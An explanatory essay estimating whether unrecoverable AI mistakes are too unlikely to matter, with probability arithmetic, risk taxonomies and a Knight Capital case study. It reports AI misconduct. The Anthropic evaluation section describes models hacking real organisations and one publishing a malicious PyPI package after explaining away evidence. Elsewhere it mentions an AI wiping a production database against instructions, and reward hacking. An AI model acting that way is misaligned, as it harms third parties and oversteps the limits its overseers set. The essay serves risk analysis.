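# Is an unrecoverable AI mistake too unlikely to matter? Estimating a risk that needs several conditions at once

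## Defining the event: what counts as an unrecoverable AI mistake

An unrecoverable AI mistake is a harm that an AI system causes without knowing that its output would do so, that no user intended, and that nobody can repair in time by any available means. It differs from the most discussed AI risks, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm or the system works against its developer. The possibility has become more serious as companies let AI systems act as well as advise, because a wrong output can then do damage before a person has read it.

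Sceptics doubt that an AI mistake could be catastrophic, because it would have to be very damaging, happen too fast or be too well hidden for anyone to stop it, and have effects that are impossible to undo. If each of these conditions is unlikely, they argue, the chance of all three together is close to zero. Critics reply that one cause can produce several of the conditions at once, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low an estimate. Assessing either argument requires a definition of the event, and the choice of definition affects the answer.

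### Four risk areas

The most useful starting point is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The paper considers how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work, could cause severe harm. It defines severe harm as harm large enough to damage humanity significantly, which excludes the loss of one firm or one city, and it distinguishes four risk areas.

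| Risk area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows they are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so | An AI system running a power grid burns out a line that needed maintenance |
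| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems together produce a harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented | AI systems take over political and economic decisions little by little, until people have lost control |

Shah and colleagues sort the risks by remedy. Misuse calls for keeping dangerous abilities away from bad actors, and misalignment calls for better training and for monitoring the system as one would an untrusted insider. A mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, applies. This is one reason they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. They also warn that the four areas overlap and leave gaps. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory, which would combine misalignment and misuse.

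### What makes a harm a mistake

In the power-grid example, the AI system in charge does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, the line burns out, and people lose electricity. Shah and colleagues count this as a mistake because the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm its developer did not intend, no user asked for or intended the harm, and the sequence of outputs was short.

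Shah and colleagues judge whether an AI system "knows" it is causing harm by where the reason for the harm lies, rather than by what the system believes. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a detector to read it from the system's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. For example, an AI system might make a joke about death that would normally be funny to a user who is at a funeral but has not mentioned it. The harm is a mistake because it results from a fact that the system never had.

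Under this test, misalignment is a broad category, and fewer things count as mistakes than in everyday speech. A bank whose AI system turns down too many applicants from a minority group would probably call that an error, but the test counts it as misalignment because some part of the model shifts its assessment according to the applicant's group. A trading system is also misaligned if it "honestly believes" its insider trades are legitimate because its training rewarded undetected fraud. In the power line example, the same burnout would count as misalignment if the system had received the maintenance record but training had taught it to give such records no weight, because the cause would then lie inside the system.

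Some cases are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of ability or a lack of information. Their present-day example is an AI system that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The sarcasm was in the text the system had read, so it lacked the skill to recognize it rather than the information.

Where the reason for a failure lies determines where a safety team has to look. Someone who could read everything inside a model could in principle find any misalignment in it, but would still miss many mistakes. For example, doctors and nurses often pass on important facts by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may choose badly. An AI system might also design a new compound with destructive properties that neither it nor anyone else foresaw, and an overseer who knew everything the system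 knew would still have had no warning.

An AI mistake must come from a short sequence of outputs, which distinguishes it from structural risks. The sequence is short if society around the system stays roughly the same while the system acts. Structural risks build up over so long a time that people could, in principle, intervene. The limit applies only to the outputs, not to their effects. For example, a system could design a compound in an afternoon, and the compound could do damage for decades.

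### A hard case at the border with misalignment

A 2026 incident shows how hard it can be to draw the line. Anthropic was testing the hacking ability of its Claude models with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

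Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, treated this as close to an honest error. The models had acted on a false belief Anthropic had given them about where they were, and the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. As in the funeral joke, the harm depended on a fact about the surroundings, but here the people in charge had told the models the opposite.

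Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew this reading. After finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely, it judged in September that the behaviour was misaligned in two ways. The models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had recklessly continued the task when this could cause harm. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Early in the run the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be an actual attack and unacceptable, but it then reasoned its way back to the view that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic found that the model could recognise much of the same evidence as real when it saw that evidence outside the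 task. Stronger hints that it was on a real system hardly changed its behaviour, and only an unmistakable statement that the system was live made it mostly stop.

By Shah and colleagues' test, the September reading fits Mythos 5 better. The decisive fact was about the model's environment, but the model had evidence of it, and its habit of discounting that evidence was intrinsic. Anthropic also suspects that training may have contributed, since many of its training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. That would also be an intrinsic reason. The model need not have lied for this to hold, and Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The case is misalignment on the broad reading of "knowingly", though it would remain open on a narrow one.

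Another incident, involving Claude Opus 4.7, is harder to classify. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Nobody had told the model which systems were off limits. Anthropic still calls the model's conduct reckless because it almost never questioned this assumption, but also found that it attacked far less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. Much of the behaviour was therefore due to missing information, and it seems fairest to call the incident a mixture of mistake and misalignment.

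Reclassifying an incident from a mistake to misalignment, or the reverse, doesn't change what happened to the victims, but it does change the estimated rate of mistakes. Someone who counts the incidents as mistakes will arrive at a higher rate than someone who counts them as misalignment, and the two may think they disagree about AI when they only define "mistake" differently. A low estimate for mistakes is therefore not an estimate of the danger from AI systems in general.

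Other researchers classify AI harms differently, which makes their figures hard to use here. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and divided them by whether someone intended the harm. The most prominent mechanism in the database is what Hoffmann calls AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions, worsening performance and biased output. Shah and colleagues would count biased output as misalignment, so a tally of AI failures overstates the number of mistakes as they define them. Hoffmann says human intent is a matter of degree, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and classes doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

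### Three requirements, at three scales

A mistake counts as unrecoverable only if it meets three requirements. It must have a high impact, meaning that the harm reaches a stated threshold. It must be too fast or too hidden for people or automatic safeguards to stop it before the harm reaches that threshold. And it must be irreversible, meaning that the damage exceeds the recovery capacity, the amount that people can still repair from backups, reserves or outside help. The burnt-out power line might well meet the second requirement, but the damage is reversible because a crew can replace the line, even if the outage is long.

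Stopping a harm is easily confused with repairing it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rate scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system by severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it is under way. They compare interruption to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence therefore belongs with the requirement that a mistake be too fast or too hidden to stop, and a high rating does not establish that the damage is irreversible.

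The definition of "unrecoverable" must also specify a scale, because a loss that destroys a firm may barely affect a country. Stix and colleagues mention an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database, the live data the business runs on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Without a backup, a loss like that can be unrecoverable for the firm. It still falls far below their threshold for national concern, about $1.4 billion, which they adapted from a 2011 United States government risk assessment. Even a loss that reaches this threshold can be recoverable for the country, since the United States has rebuilt after hurricanes that cost many times as much.

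For humanity as a whole, the comparable event is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues reserve their highest category, "Strict" loss of control, for outcomes as final as human extinction, and set the top of their economic scale at $550 trillion, nearly 400,000 times the national threshold. Severe harm, as Shah and colleagues define it, is a lower bar because it includes events that damage humanity significantly but leave it able to rebuild.

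An estimate made for one of these scales can't be applied to another until someone restates the impact threshold and reassesses the other requirements. Suppose one firm in a thousand permanently loses essential data each year through an AI mistake. To turn this into a figure for a country, one would have to estimate how often such a loss reaches national size. The other requirements would change too. A larger harm may take longer to unfold and attract more attention, which gives people more chance to stop it. A country can also draw on reserves that a single firm lacks and get help from abroad, though humanity as a whole has no outside helper. A wiped database is therefore poor evidence that an AI mistake could end civilisation, and a low probability of extinction doesn't mean that a hospital is unlikely to lose its patient records.

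### Probability, conditional probability and independence

The sceptical argument is a conjunctive estimate, which means it calculates the probability of an event by multiplying the probabilities of everything that must happen for the event to occur.

A probability is a number from 0, for something that cannot happen, to 1, for something certain. A 30 per cent chance of rain is a probability of 0.3, and if the forecasts are good, it will rain on about three in ten of the days given that chance. A probability also needs a stated period or occasion. The chance that an AI system makes a mistake in one task differs from the chance that it makes one in a year of tasks, just as the chance of rain tomorrow differs from the chance of rain this month.

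A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. If a commuter's train is late on one morning in ten over the year, but on one in two when it snows, the probability of a late train given snow is 0.5, although the overall probability is 0.1.

Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the chance of the other. If the commuter tosses a coin at breakfast and it lands heads, the train is just as likely to be late as before.

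To find the chance that two things both happen, one multiplies the probability of the first by the conditional probability of the second:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If it snows on one morning in twenty, and trains are late on half of snowy mornings, the chance of snow and a late train on the same morning is 1/20 × 1/2, or one in forty. If trains are late on one morning in ten overall, using that figure instead would give 1/20 × 1/10, or one in two hundred, which is five times too small. Multiplying the overall figures gives the right answer only when the two events are independent, such as a coin toss and a late train.

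The same rule extends to the three requirements. Given that an AI system has made a mistake, the chance that the mistake is unrecoverable at a stated scale is

P(high impact) × P(too fast or too hidden to stop, given high impact) × P(irreversible, given both)

where every term refers to mistakes of the kind under study. The formula holds whether or not the requirements are connected. What it does not allow is filling the second and third places with figures for mistakes in general, most of which are small, unless there is reason to think that high-impact mistakes are just as easy to stop and to repair as the rest.

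## Writing out the case that the risk is negligible

Sceptics seldom set their argument out step by step. At its strongest it has four premises:

1. Most mistakes are small.
2. People or automatic monitors usually notice the large ones.
3. Whoever notices a mistake can usually stop it or repair the damage.
4. A catastrophe needs all of these protections to fail on the same occasion.

Everyday experience supports the first premise. When an AI system misreads a date or writes a faulty line of code, somebody usually loses a few minutes. Even dangerous actions often do no damage. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports how often agents' dangerous attempts did damage, for nine database programs and under two conditions. In the worse condition, 383 of 2,034 attempts did damage, about 19 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent in the other. The rate varied widely by program.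 In the worse condition, none of 246 attempts on Cassandra did damage, compared with 55 of 155 on Valkey. These agents ran on small models, and "damage" here includes harm far short of high impact, so the results support the premise but don't provide a figure for it.

Larger mistakes are also easier to notice. When a power line burns out, thousands of customers know within seconds, whereas a wrong entry in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years. Once operators know about a mistake, they can switch the system off, restore a backup or call for outside help.

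### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an AI system has made a mistake with real consequences for the firm that uses it. Say that the chance of high impact is 0.01, that one high-impact mistake in ten is too fast or too hidden to stop, and that one in a hundred of those is also irreversible. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. The chance that the mistake is unrecoverable for the firm is then

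0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Out of 100,000 such mistakes, 1,000 would have a high impact, 100 of those would also escape every attempt to stop them, and one of the 100 would be beyond repair.

The conclusion holds even if the inputs are fairly inaccurate. If the sceptic has set one figure ten times too low, the corrected risk is still 1 in 10,000. For harm to a country or to humanity, 0.01 would be much too high an estimate of the chance of high impact, because hardly any mistakes are that large. A sceptic can also accept that the requirements are connected and argue that the connection lowers the risk, since a large harm attracts more attention and more money for repairs than a small one.

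### Google DeepMind's reasons

Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without arithmetic. They find it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper.

One argument that the risk is negligible is that defences against attackers should also stop accidents. Where misuse is plausible, engineers try to build protections that hold against someone looking for a way through, and an AI system that has merely made a mistake isn't looking for one. For example, a bank may require two people to approve every large transfer in case one of them is a thief. Those two people might also catch a transfer to which an AI system has added a zero.

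This works only where somebody has built such defences and the AI system has to pass through them. Firms give AI agents passwords and permissions to do their work, and a defence that depends on withholding these can't stop an agent that already has them. Defenders also concentrate on what attackers are likely to want, while a mistake can happen anywhere. Shah and colleagues advise treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, which would close much of this gap, but only at firms that follow the advice.

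Shah and colleagues rely on safety engineering where accidents are the main worry, as in heavy industry. They say it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They add that this is partly because severe harm is "a very high bar", a caveat that weakens the argument considerably. An industrial accident can kill thousands of people without significantly damaging humanity, so the lack of severe harm is only weak evidence that the precautions work. It may mostly mean that few people have ever been in a position to do that much damage by accident.

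Using the record as a guide to AI also assumes that developers will take the same precautions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, agrees that standard safety engineering should reduce accidents significantly if developers implement it properly. But it warns that the software industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things conflicts with the slow, methodical testing that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear engineering require.

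Shah and colleagues also expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes. That is probably right about errors like the glue on the pizza, but greater ability helps less when the system was never given the relevant fact. Such gaps are more likely when an agent splits a job into layers of smaller tasks. The part working on one task may not be given the goals and limits of the whole job, and the part that assembles the results may lack information about how the others reached them. Shah and colleagues compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which happened after senior managers did not take concerns from lower-level staff seriously enough.

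Some evidence suggests that greater capability can even make matters worse. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) measured how often AI agents behave unsafely after running into ordinary, harmless digital errors. OpenAI's newer, more capable models appeared more prone to the unsafe reactions that require coding and hacking skill, perhaps because their training had covered such tasks. Some of these reactions would count as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' test, so the finding is only partly about mistakes. A research paper co-written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported. An agent can therefore get better at a task on average and still fail unpredictably.

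### The proposed remedies

Shah and colleagues list four remedies, which lower different parts of the estimate.

| Remedy | Example | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI systems more capable | Work that developers are already doing | The number of mistakes |
| Keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes | American and Chinese leaders have affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The chance of high impact |
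| Use shields, which verify that an action is safe before the system carries it out | An AI system for cooling data centres that has to stay within safe operating limits | The chance that nothing stops the mistake |
| Deploy in stages, moving to higher stakes as engineers find and fix problems | Self-driving cars | The number of mistakes left once the stakes are high |

None of these remedies helps anyone repair the damage afterwards, so a sceptic needs another reason to think that irreversible harm is rare.

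Keeping AI away from extreme stakes is the most direct of the four, and Shah and colleagues think it would have little downside, because there are few settings where a handful of actions could cause severe harm without an adversary. The two exceptions they name are military use and research that produces harmful technologies.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the same idea a condition that a developer must show is met. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, in this case an AI agent producing research papers inside a datacentre. The sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as one planned by a highly competent adversary. It then argues that the stakes are still low, because the agent could not cause an unacceptable outcome with only a few actions. This argument depends on the agent being able to affect the outside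 world only through what leaves the datacentre. It also depends on continued training to keep the error rate down, because errors that are harmless individually could together cause an unacceptable outcome.

### The checkpoints argument

Some sceptics of AI catastrophe use an argument with the same structure about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than humans at almost every kind of thinking. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct it from popular writing in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) and call it the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. They could choose differently at each of these checkpoints. The psychologist Steven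 Pinker's version is that nobody should build a doomsday computer. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the machines off, although he has since described AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could hack or manipulate its way past the later checkpoints. Refusing to build one is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate to forbid it. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the risk.

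The reply about hacking and manipulation hardly applies to mistakes. A system that has made an honest error does not hide copies of itself or outwit the engineer trying to shut it down, so the checkpoints argument is stronger for mistakes than for the danger its supporters had in mind. Other parts of the criticism still apply. People may fail to recognise the danger, and a system that is making a mistake can't warn them of it. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that shutting down an AI system that power grids and financial networks depend on could disrupt society. People might therefore notice a mistake in time and still hesitate to stop it.

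### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor deal with accidents directly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they give developers and the firms that use AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents, as with other technologies. They think market forces will often be enough to make companies careful, and that regulation should fill the gaps. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, known for caution, became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

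Narayanan and Kapoor propose safeguards for each of the three requirements. Organisations can limit the impact of a mistake by giving an AI system access only to what its task requires, and by requiring it to perform well on minor work before they trust it with anything important. Circuit breakers can stop a fast mistake by automatically halting operations that cross a set limit. Designers can also make actions reversible so that mistakes can be repaired, an element missing from Shah and colleagues' list.

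The history of circuit breakers also shows a weakness in the argument. Stock markets adopted new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading may have contributed to. People could learn from the crash because the markets recovered. Learning from accidents works much less well when the first accident is unrecoverable.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect countries to be careful too, because most of the harm from an accident falls on the country that allowed it. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

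They also describe how their optimism might prove wrong. Competition could push companies or governments into deploying AI carelessly. A single company could become so large that its failure harms everyone, for instance if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and caused a catastrophic loss of data. They call this "certainly possible", but consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. An AI agent could also escape and copy itself, which they treat as a misalignment risk.

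Their main protection against the remaining risk is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which is mostly about misuse, they call governments' efforts to build resilience underwhelming. This is a problem for anyone who cites their work to support a low estimate of irreversible harm, because that estimate depends on recovery capacity that governments have been slow to build.

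### Extinction by accident

The case is strongest for the largest harm, human extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), an article for Scientific American, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes a project in which he, an engineer and a mathematician asked whether an AI system that tried to exterminate humanity through nuclear war, disease or climate change could succeed. They concluded that it would fail unless it could adopt extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after society had collapsed.

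Vermeer adds that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, because humans are too numerous and too spread out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and even the world's entire stock of more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. This is a good reason to think a single mistake is very unlikely to cause extinction. But we can infer little from it about lesser catastrophes, which the team deliberately left out, and a disease that deadly would be severe harm by any definition.

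### Who multiplies the probabilities?

None of these writers states the three-part product. Shah and colleagues argue informally from the quality of safeguards. Swoboda and colleagues attach no probabilities to the checkpoints in their reconstruction, and Vermeer attaches none to the four abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject numerical estimates of AI risk, arguing that there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. By that standard, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is as baseless as an alarmingly high one.

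Someone can name all the requirements together without concluding that the risk is negligible. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, an article for Columbia Engineering, Kostis Kaffes warns firms about mistakes that happen quietly, quickly and at scale, through actions they can't necessarily undo. He treats this combination as a realistic danger to plan for, and notes that a firm may take hours or days to notice a problem.

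*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets a numerical limit on the probability of harm from mistakes, in a worked safety case for a company called RobotCorp. The case requires the probability of harm without human malice to stay below 1 in 20,000 and divides this allowance equally between mistakes and scheming by the AI agent, so the limit for mistakes is 1 in 40,000. The company would have to show that it can meet this limit, a task the case leaves to a separate document. The limit also comes from dividing a total between two causes of harm, whereas the sceptic multiplies the probabilities of the conditions required for a single event.

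### What the argument must assume

The step from a small product to a negligible risk depends on three assumptions:

- All the requirements are necessary. This is true by definition of an unrecoverable mistake, but a sceptic who dismisses catastrophe in general must also rule out other routes to it, such as a mistake that people notice and could stop but leave running because a shutdown would cost too much.
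- The probabilities may be multiplied, which takes either independence or figures drawn from high-impact mistakes.
- AI systems make few enough mistakes. The figure of 1 in 100,000 applies to one consequential mistake, and at that rate 100,000 of them would produce one unrecoverable loss on average.

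## Turning "damaging", "fast", "hidden" and "irreversible" into quantities

To estimate how often mistakes are unrecoverable, one has to define "fast" and "hidden", since neither word means much by itself. An error that corrupts ten records a day is slow for a firm that checks every morning, but may be too fast for one that checks once a year. Whether the firm can undo the damage depends on how many records are corrupted by the time the error stops.

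The words describe parts of one race between damage and repair:

loss = immediate damage + damage rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

A mistake is unrecoverable when the total damage exceeds the recovery capacity. Immediate damage is the damage done before anyone could react. Time to notice runs from the start of the damage until someone who can act learns of it, and time to stop runs from then until the damage ends. Suppose a firm can repair 50 units of damage, where a unit might be a million dollars or a thousand customer records. If an error does 10 units of damage at once and 8 more every hour, the firm has five hours in total to notice the error and stop the damage.

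Engineers who keep online services running use nearly the same calculation. Brown's *Know thy enemy* describes how Google first sorted its customers' risks into a grid by likelihood and impact. Most risks landed in the same box, and the grid couldn't rank a rare catastrophe against a frequent nuisance. Google's engineers switched to expected loss, which adds the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplies the total by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. "Repair" here means getting the service working again, so the time to repair corresponds to the time to stop.

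Expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show whether any single loss would be unrecoverable. A one-hour fault that happens ten times a year and a 100-hour fault that happens once a decade both average ten hours of downtime a year. A firm that can survive no more than 50 hours offline would recover from the first but not the second. The estimate therefore has to include the probability that a single loss exceeds what the firm can survive.

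### Fast or hidden

A fast mistake has a high damage rate, and a hidden one takes a long time to notice. Either way, damage can build up before anyone stops it. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) gives the example of a software update that breaks a small share of requests. Nobody notices for a day, but engineers reverse it quickly once they do. Such a fault can do serious harm even though its damage rate is low.

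Someone who lists "damaging, fast, hidden and irreversible" as four conditions and multiplies their probabilities is counting only mistakes that are both fast and hidden. Suppose that one high-impact mistake in ten is too fast to stop, one in ten is too well hidden, and the two are independent. Only one in a hundred is both, but the chance that at least one applies is

0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19

which is 19 times higher. The sceptic's calculation in the previous section avoided this error by using a single figure for "too fast or too hidden", but that figure has to cover both routes.

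### Catastrophes made of moderate values

A mistake can also be unrecoverable without being especially fast or well hidden. Suppose an error does 10 units of damage an hour at the firm that can repair 50 units. Staff notice it after four hours and need two more to stop it, so the loss is 60 units, more than the firm can repair. Yet the error would not count as fast if the threshold were over 20 units an hour, or as hidden if the threshold were over a day.

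How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. The table below sorts 10,000 hypothetical mistakes by damage rate and duration. On each measure, 90 per cent have the lowest value, 9 per cent the middle one and 1 per cent the highest.

| Damage rate | Stopped after 1 hour | Stopped after 6 hours | Stopped after 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit an hour | 8,100 mistakes, loss of 1 | 810 mistakes, loss of 6 | 90 mistakes, loss of 30 |
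| 10 units an hour | 810 mistakes, loss of 10 | 81 mistakes, loss of 60 | 9 mistakes, loss of 300 |
| 25 units an hour | 90 mistakes, loss of 25 | 9 mistakes, loss of 150 | 1 mistake, loss of 750 |

A loss of more than 50 units occurs in 100 of the 10,000 cases, and in 81 of those both quantities have their middle value. Counting only the mistakes that pass both tests finds one case, so the estimate is a hundred times too low. Counting the mistakes that pass either test finds 199, but the firm could repair 180 of them, and the count still leaves out the 81 cases with two middle values.

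The damage rate and the duration are independent in this example, so the sceptic is right to multiply 1/100 by 1/100 and get 1 in 10,000. The sceptic's error is testing each quantity against its own threshold before combining them, instead of working out the loss from each mistake and comparing that with capacity. Any connection between the quantities would be a further source of error.

The size of the gap depends on the invented figures. If the firm could repair 100 units instead of 50, the 81 moderate cases would become recoverable and only 19 unrecoverable cases would remain. This supports the sceptics who trust in resilience, because added repair capacity can remove most of the risk.

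The three requirements can also overlap. If the firm in the example counts any loss above 50 units as high impact, then every high-impact mistake is also one that was not stopped in time and that exceeded the recovery capacity. The formula for the three requirements still holds, but its second and third probabilities are both 1, so multiplying by them doesn't reduce the risk.

Climate researchers face a similar problem when they judge a disaster by the weather that caused it. *Ensemble climate-impact modelling* (van der Wiel, Selten and colleagues) examines how moderate weather can have extreme impacts, and notes that similar weather may affect society very differently depending on when and where it occurs.

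### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost this kind of race on August 1, 2012, because of an ordinary software error. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, describes the error in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an obsolete function on that server began sending orders without tracking which ones had already gone through. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million on them, or about $10 million a minute.

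Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them. Heavy trading also made the firm's monitoring tool lag, so the high damage rate made the problem harder to see.

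Knight had a chance to prevent its losses before trading opened. In the preceding hour and a half, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk used test data in the live market by mistake. That loss was recoverable and could have served as a broader warning, but Knight fixed only that weakness and did not ask whether other systems could send faulty orders.

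Knight survived with $400 million from outside investors, who received shares convertible into a 73 per cent stake (Associated Press, 2012). The firm probably could not have recovered from the loss alone, and its existing shareholders lost control in the rescue. The loss was easily recoverable for the United States, at about a third of the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use as their threshold for national concern.

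The case also shows where the formula is too simple. The damage rate can change during an incident, as it did when the engineers spread the fault. Recovery capacity can change too. If a service keeps deleted files for 48 hours, an error discovered in the 49th hour may be irreversible even though no more files have been deleted. Nobody can undo a death, so where lives are at stake, recovery capacity has to mean the losses a society can suffer and still rebuild.

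### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the same race more abstractly. It defines a situation as low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system, so that they can correct bad behaviour before the system does anything irreversible.

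In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most damage one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The system can therefore do at most ρk damage before anyone corrects it. Here ρ corresponds to the damage rate and k to the time to notice and stop.

Christiano wants the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T over T decisions. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, and leaving out a constant factor, the limit is 1,000 units for 10,000 decisions and 10,000 units for a million, so the limit per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01 units. This is reassuring only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano also relies on a mathematical result that does not cover neural networks, although he expects them to behave similarly.

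A falling average is not enough when a single decision can be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, because they learn by trying everything. The three instead judge an AI agent by its chance of getting through all its decisions without a catastrophe, and let it ask a mentor for help. They prove that in general the agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if ordinary methods could learn the mentor's way of acting, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk approaches zero.

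*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets a stricter standard for safety where errors are irreparable. There, the total shortfall must shrink towards zero as the planned period of use gets longer, whereas in a low-stakes setting the total may keep growing as long as the average falls. Sceptics who say that people can usually stop or repair a mistake are in effect saying that most uses of AI are low-stakes. They may well be right, but each use needs its own check of how much damage the system can do before anyone corrects it.

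### Problems nobody thinks to look for

People can't correct a problem they don't recognise. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that engineers usually make things work by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks that humanity probably survives if this works for AI, and that the dangerous cases are therefore mostly those in which it doesn't.

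In his main example, a user asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, and the user shares the plans online. The user never asks whether people could easily turn the design into a bomb, though the model would have answered yes. However much people test the generator as a power source, they won't find the danger, and by the time anyone discovers it, the plans have already spread widely.

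His historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm to people appeared only after decades of large-scale use, so no laboratory test would have revealed it in time. Humanity survived leaded gasoline, so the example is better evidence that a harm can stay hidden for decades than that such a harm is unrecoverable.

The fusion example also fits awkwardly with Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake. The model could have predicted the danger, so the reason for the harm is intrinsic, and somebody would still have to build the bomb deliberately. Their own example of a new compound with unforeseen destructive properties is a clearer case of a mistake that people don't know to look for.

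Trying to correct mistakes can lengthen the time it takes to notice them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks training AI systems on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person giving the rating. In one real case, an AI system learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to be grasping it.

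In the comments on the essay, a critic objected that Wentworth treats the design cycle as either working or failing, when it can work to different degrees. The critic argued that a method that fixes some problems while hiding others could still make the difference to survival. Wentworth replied that companies already fix the problems that are easy to notice, so further research on them adds little. The critic's view is more useful for estimating the risk from mistakes. In the worked example, if staff had noticed the error an hour earlier, the loss would have been 50 units, which the firm could only just have repaired.

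Another objection is that companies and governments hide problems all the time without destroying the world. Wentworth answers that people with twentieth-century technology had few ways to wipe out humanity. Competition is another explanation, since a badly run firm usually fails before its hidden problems can endanger everyone else. But the firm's failure doesn't protect society from a dangerous product that has already spread.

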